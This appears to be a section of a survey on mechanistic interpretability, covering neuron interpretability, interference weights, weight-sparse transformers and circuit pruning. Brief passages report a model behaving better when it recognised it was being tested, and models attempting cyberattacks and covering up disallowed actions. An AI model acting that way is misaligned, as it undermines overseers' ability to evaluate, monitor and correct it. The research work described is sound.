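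### Does a neuron have one job?

A small circuit is easier to understand only if we can also tell what each neuron in it does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model divides its MLP layers into many small networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations in each forward pass, which raised the loss by 2.9%. The strongest activations therefore account for most of what the neurons do. Different neurons are strongly active on different tokens, so this doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. As Bushnaq argued about SAEs, a small rise in loss can also correspond to a large drop in ability.

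They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by computational role, based on which earlier parts of the model caused them and how later parts used them. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had more than one distinct role, but usually only a few.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested these in three ways:

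- **Detection:** Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations, in passages where the neuron was strongly active, recovered 73% of the damage from ablating it, relative to the most that was recoverable.
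- **Writing new text:** The descriptions were good enough for a model to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because even a vague description such as "legal language" would exclude most of it. The simulation test is more demanding because the predictions have to work inside the model, but it covers only strong activations.

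Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons write to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in connection with both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes the name "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

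In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time only about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show how often a neuron contributes one concept in one context and a different one in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so a fact can be interpretable even when it is spread across many neurons.

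Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

### A challenge to superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published alongside Goodfire's study, Nick Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, now rejects that paper's best-known example, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons for later layers to recover. According to the essay, no later neuron uses that combination.

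Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layers to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. With a modified architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions didn't combine unrelated things either, but they were broader, such as one for all cars where a larger version had neurons for particular kinds.

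Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to neurons that extend their role step by step during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

A neuron in this kind of model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the estimate preliminary. The figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

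Other studies support the older view. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that many neurons in language models respond to several distinct patterns. Its method separates these patterns and revises the explanations. In three open models, this predicted activations better than explaining each neuron in a single pass. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons did.

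Neither result directly contradicts the essay. AlexNet is an old architecture, and Cammarata expects old architectures to have less interpretable neurons. *NeuronScope* groups the texts that activate a neuron by meaning, while Tigges and colleagues group activations by their role in the computation. The "John" neuron would have two meanings by the first standard and arguably one role by the second. The role matters more for describing circuits. But researchers who keep looking for a common role could make almost any neuron appear to have one, so their descriptions should also predict activations on new text.

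### Weights that connect unrelated features

Even if every unit had a clear meaning, it might still be difficult to read a circuit from the weights between units. The units are connected through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units, so some units write in directions that others happen to read from, even though the connection serves no purpose. These connections are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that Anthropic studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid them. A graph for one prompt includes only features active on that prompt, so most interference weights don't appear.

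In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output logits. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

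They measured a weight's effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the loss. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, so the model would predict better without it.

For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". The largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse, but it has little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place, below "T", which follows "IN" more often.

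For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and made sense. But helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone doesn't distinguish them. The most effective weights in the model were nearly all helpful.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. The last column of the table is calculated from the total of 331 million.

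| Share of weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) | Weights remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 | About 182 million |
| 30% | 0.01 | About 99 million |
| 15% | 0.07 | About 50 million |

Most of the connections are dispensable, but tens of millions remain for a model with 2.9 million parameters. A better measure of importance probably wouldn't lower that number much, since 47.6% of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Many of these help very little, though. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness. That would still be about 8 million weights, and removing the rest at once could have effects that the estimate doesn't capture.

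Turner and colleagues think the units are the main problem, because describing the same model can take many weights in one set of units and few in another. Their transcoder also has several polysemantic features, and the four heads probably each have more than one function. The "utions" example connects a token directly to an output, so it doesn't depend on the transcoder, but it might be a result of the model's short training, since the loss was still falling when training ended.

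This result is compatible with most neurons having one main function. A neuron's output vector can also overlap by accident with the input vectors of later neurons, so a circuit read from the weights between neurons could contain the same false connections. Tigges and colleagues partly avoid this by tracing what happens on actual text. Their findings are good evidence that one can describe neurons individually, but describing every neuron would not by itself explain how they work together.

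### How two laboratories changed their priorities

The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which did much of the work on features, have both moved away from trying to decompose models completely. DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, saying it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, both its own and other people's. The obstacles it listed included superposition across layers, self-repair, and the growing complexity of models that act over many steps. It also saw no sign that the approximation errors of learned features were going away.

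The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, mostly by reducing their error for a given number of active features. In hindsight, it found this measure hard to interpret, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned more from practical tests. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers SAEs useful for finding things researchers weren't looking for, but no longer makes them a priority.

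The post uses pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of what partial understanding can achieve. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it could recognise that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the best such direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did no better.

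DeepMind's team doesn't rule out that complete reverse engineering could succeed with more time, and calls it one bet among several. A commenter on the post objected that judging research by its expected impact discourages the curiosity that often leads to scientific breakthroughs, since hardly anyone can predict how a breakthrough will be useful.

Jack Lindsey described a similar change in Anthropic's team a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

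Lindsey emphasizes new needs more than DeepMind's team did. Models have attempted real cyberattacks and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Monitoring what a model writes may therefore become less reliable, so Anthropic wants methods that inspect the model's activations directly.

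## Can models be made whose circuits use only a few parts?

Circuits in ordinary transformers may be tangled because training rewards good predictions, however many connections they take. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to change this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training models in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero.

### Training with mostly zero weights

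Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started by keeping every weight and reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

With so few weights, a neuron can read from or write to only a few of the residual stream's dimensions, which the paper calls channels. This should discourage superposition, because spreading one concept over many channels would use up scarce weights.

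The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than heads and MLP layers. A node is a single neuron, a single dimension of a head's queries, keys or values, or a single channel that a component reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the model with learned masks, which work like the gates in Edge Pruning but act on nodes. A mask of 0 freezes a node at its average activation over the training data. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

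At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code equally well. Some of this reduction is automatic, because Gao and colleagues mainly measure size in edges, and a node in a dense model has an edge to nearly every other node it could connect to. Ablating a circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

### Closing a string

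One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer become active. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it classifies the mark.
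2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. It attends from the last token to the quotation mark and copies the type, which raises the logit for the matching mark.

Let d_j be the detector's value at position j, t_j the classifier's value and q the query at the last token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head computes

output = Σ_j A_j t_j, where A_j is proportional to exp(q d_j)

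Suppose q is 1, and d is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The mark then gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20), or about 88%, of the attention. If t is +1 at a double mark, −1 at a single one and 0 at all other tokens, the head outputs about +0.88 or −0.88.

The head's query seems to be the same for any text. Fixing it at a constant across all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147 nats. The constant query therefore loses about 18% of what the head contributes, measured on all kinds of code and not just the task.

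The two neurons, the key, and the value have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance. Some, but not all, of its nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data.

### An explanation that predicted a failure

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One head attends equally to every token and averages a value that is high only at opening brackets. If that average is high enough, a second head raises the logit for two closing brackets.

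An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. If the value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, while a nested list with two in 40 tokens has an average of 0.05. The model can therefore be expected to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and to close a flat list with too many if a comment before it contains unmatched opening brackets.

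The model made both mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models may use a similar average, although other mechanisms could fail in the same way. Correctly predicting new errors is better evidence for an explanation than a high score on the prompts used to find the circuit.

This circuit needed more work by hand: Gao and colleagues removed parts they judged redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. They describe six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Their description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without starting from the task.

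### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion by other means. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

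For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But Gao and colleagues couldn't keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as unsolved. In harder tasks, concepts also remained spread over several nodes that had other functions. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that the method has "a terrible cost", which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

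Limiting activations instead of weights may take less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active on any token. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could recognise when the neuron would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% by chance. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12. However, each circuit explains only one prompt and contains only MLP neurons.

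Across 35 such models, cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many total neurons to reach the same loss. Nobody knows whether this holds for larger models or more varied text.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work using English short stories. Drori counted nodes instead of edges and also found smaller circuits in the sparse models for two tasks, choosing a pronoun and a simplified version of IOI. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

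However, pruning could also produce circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This makes no sense as English, but pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared to about 10 for the real pronoun task.

Even for real tasks, the circuits could work differently from the model. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of that head's queries and keys, so it attended equally to every token. The pruned circuit still worked because the head's remaining values were large only at names. In other circuits, nodes had different meanings before and after pruning.

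Drori then tested whether circuits for the simplified IOI task worked on new prompts. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could be right by choosing either the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave it almost no probability.

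Normalisation is part of the problem. As in self-repair, it enlarges whatever remains after pruning, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger but didn't always generalise better.

Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. The results also don't apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because Drori replaced pruned nodes with zeros rather than averages. Drori found that zeros gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. A commenter on Drori's post recommended testing with random or worst-case partial ablations, as in adversarial parameter decomposition.

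### Can a single weight be explained?

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying each weight on ordinary text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions describing those places with conditions such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

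To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only where its description applies reduces that rise to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.75. A weight counted as interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25, and the description applied to no more than half of the text.

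| Model | Interpretable on one new sample of text | Reliably interpretable across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude zero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. Sparse training made nonzero weights about six times as likely to be interpretable, but most still failed the test.

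Some descriptions may have failed because they were too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when its description could refer only to the current token, because the same mark can open or close a string. It scored 0.83 when the description could also refer to the previous eight tokens. Even a successful description identifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

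### Starting from an existing model

Because sparse models take so much compute, researchers have also tried to simplify existing models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. Training required the predictions to stay accurate when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

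They then changed one channel that represented the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, and used a bridge to make the matching change in a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the dense model uses matching information, but not that it uses the same circuit.

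Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a trained weight matrix W as a product AB, where both A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. The method chooses A and B so that the product gives nearly the same outputs as W on sample text.

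They replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B. Their circuits needed fewer edges than circuits made of transcoder features when both replacements preserved the model equally well. Two exact factorisations of the GPT-2 matrix into dense parts needed more edges, so the advantage comes from the zeros, not just from splitting the matrix.

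Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder because the errors accumulated. The loss after replacement was 3.90, and fine-tuning the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. However, about 32% of the weights were nonzero in this comparison, far more than in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues.

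Training can also simplify only the attention patterns. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty on the number of tokens each head attends to, while keeping the loss close to its original level. The models kept only 0.22% and 0.44% of their connections between tokens. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task required 61 heads before this training and 9 after it.

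### Concentrating one behaviour

Senthil Kumar's circuit condensation simplifies the connections for one chosen behaviour. It starts with the full graph and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30% by giving them values from a corrupted prompt.
3. Train a small set of added weights so that the model's predictions through the remaining edges match the original model's.
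4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of prediction error on other text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tested this on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unchanged models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without the added weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model rather than from a better search.

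Nineteen of the circuits were small enough to test every subset of their edges. In eleven of these, no smaller subset still worked. Testing every subset would be impossible in a circuit with hundreds of edges.

### Does the small circuit explain the original model?

A model that matches the original's predictions may still compute them differently. Draye and colleagues say they don't aim to preserve the original circuits. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, only about 40% to 50% of GPT-2's most important heads were still among the most important after their training.

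Senthil Kumar has better evidence of continuity. Circuits found in the unchanged models usually contained every edge of the condensed circuits, compared with 8% of the edges in random sets of the same size. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. In 10 of the 11 possible comparisons, they predicted the original model's mistakes better than circuits of equal size from the unchanged model.

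The condensed circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. A circuit of similar accuracy from the unchanged model has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. Condensation therefore removed many heads with no known role, but also some from the original mechanism, including three of the eight backup name movers.

An intervention on the S-inhibition heads suggests that the balance between mechanisms changed too. Senthil Kumar swapped the information these heads pass on, which should make the model choose the other name. This worked on 93% of prompts in the condensed circuit but on only 64.5% in the unmodified model, probably because that model has other routes to the answer. Someone who studied only the condensed circuit would overestimate how much these heads control the original model's answer.

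This difference wouldn't matter if the condensed model replaced the original, since the circuit would then describe the model in use. But condensation simplifies only the behaviour it targets, and it raised perplexity on a separate set of Wikipedia articles by a median of 9%.
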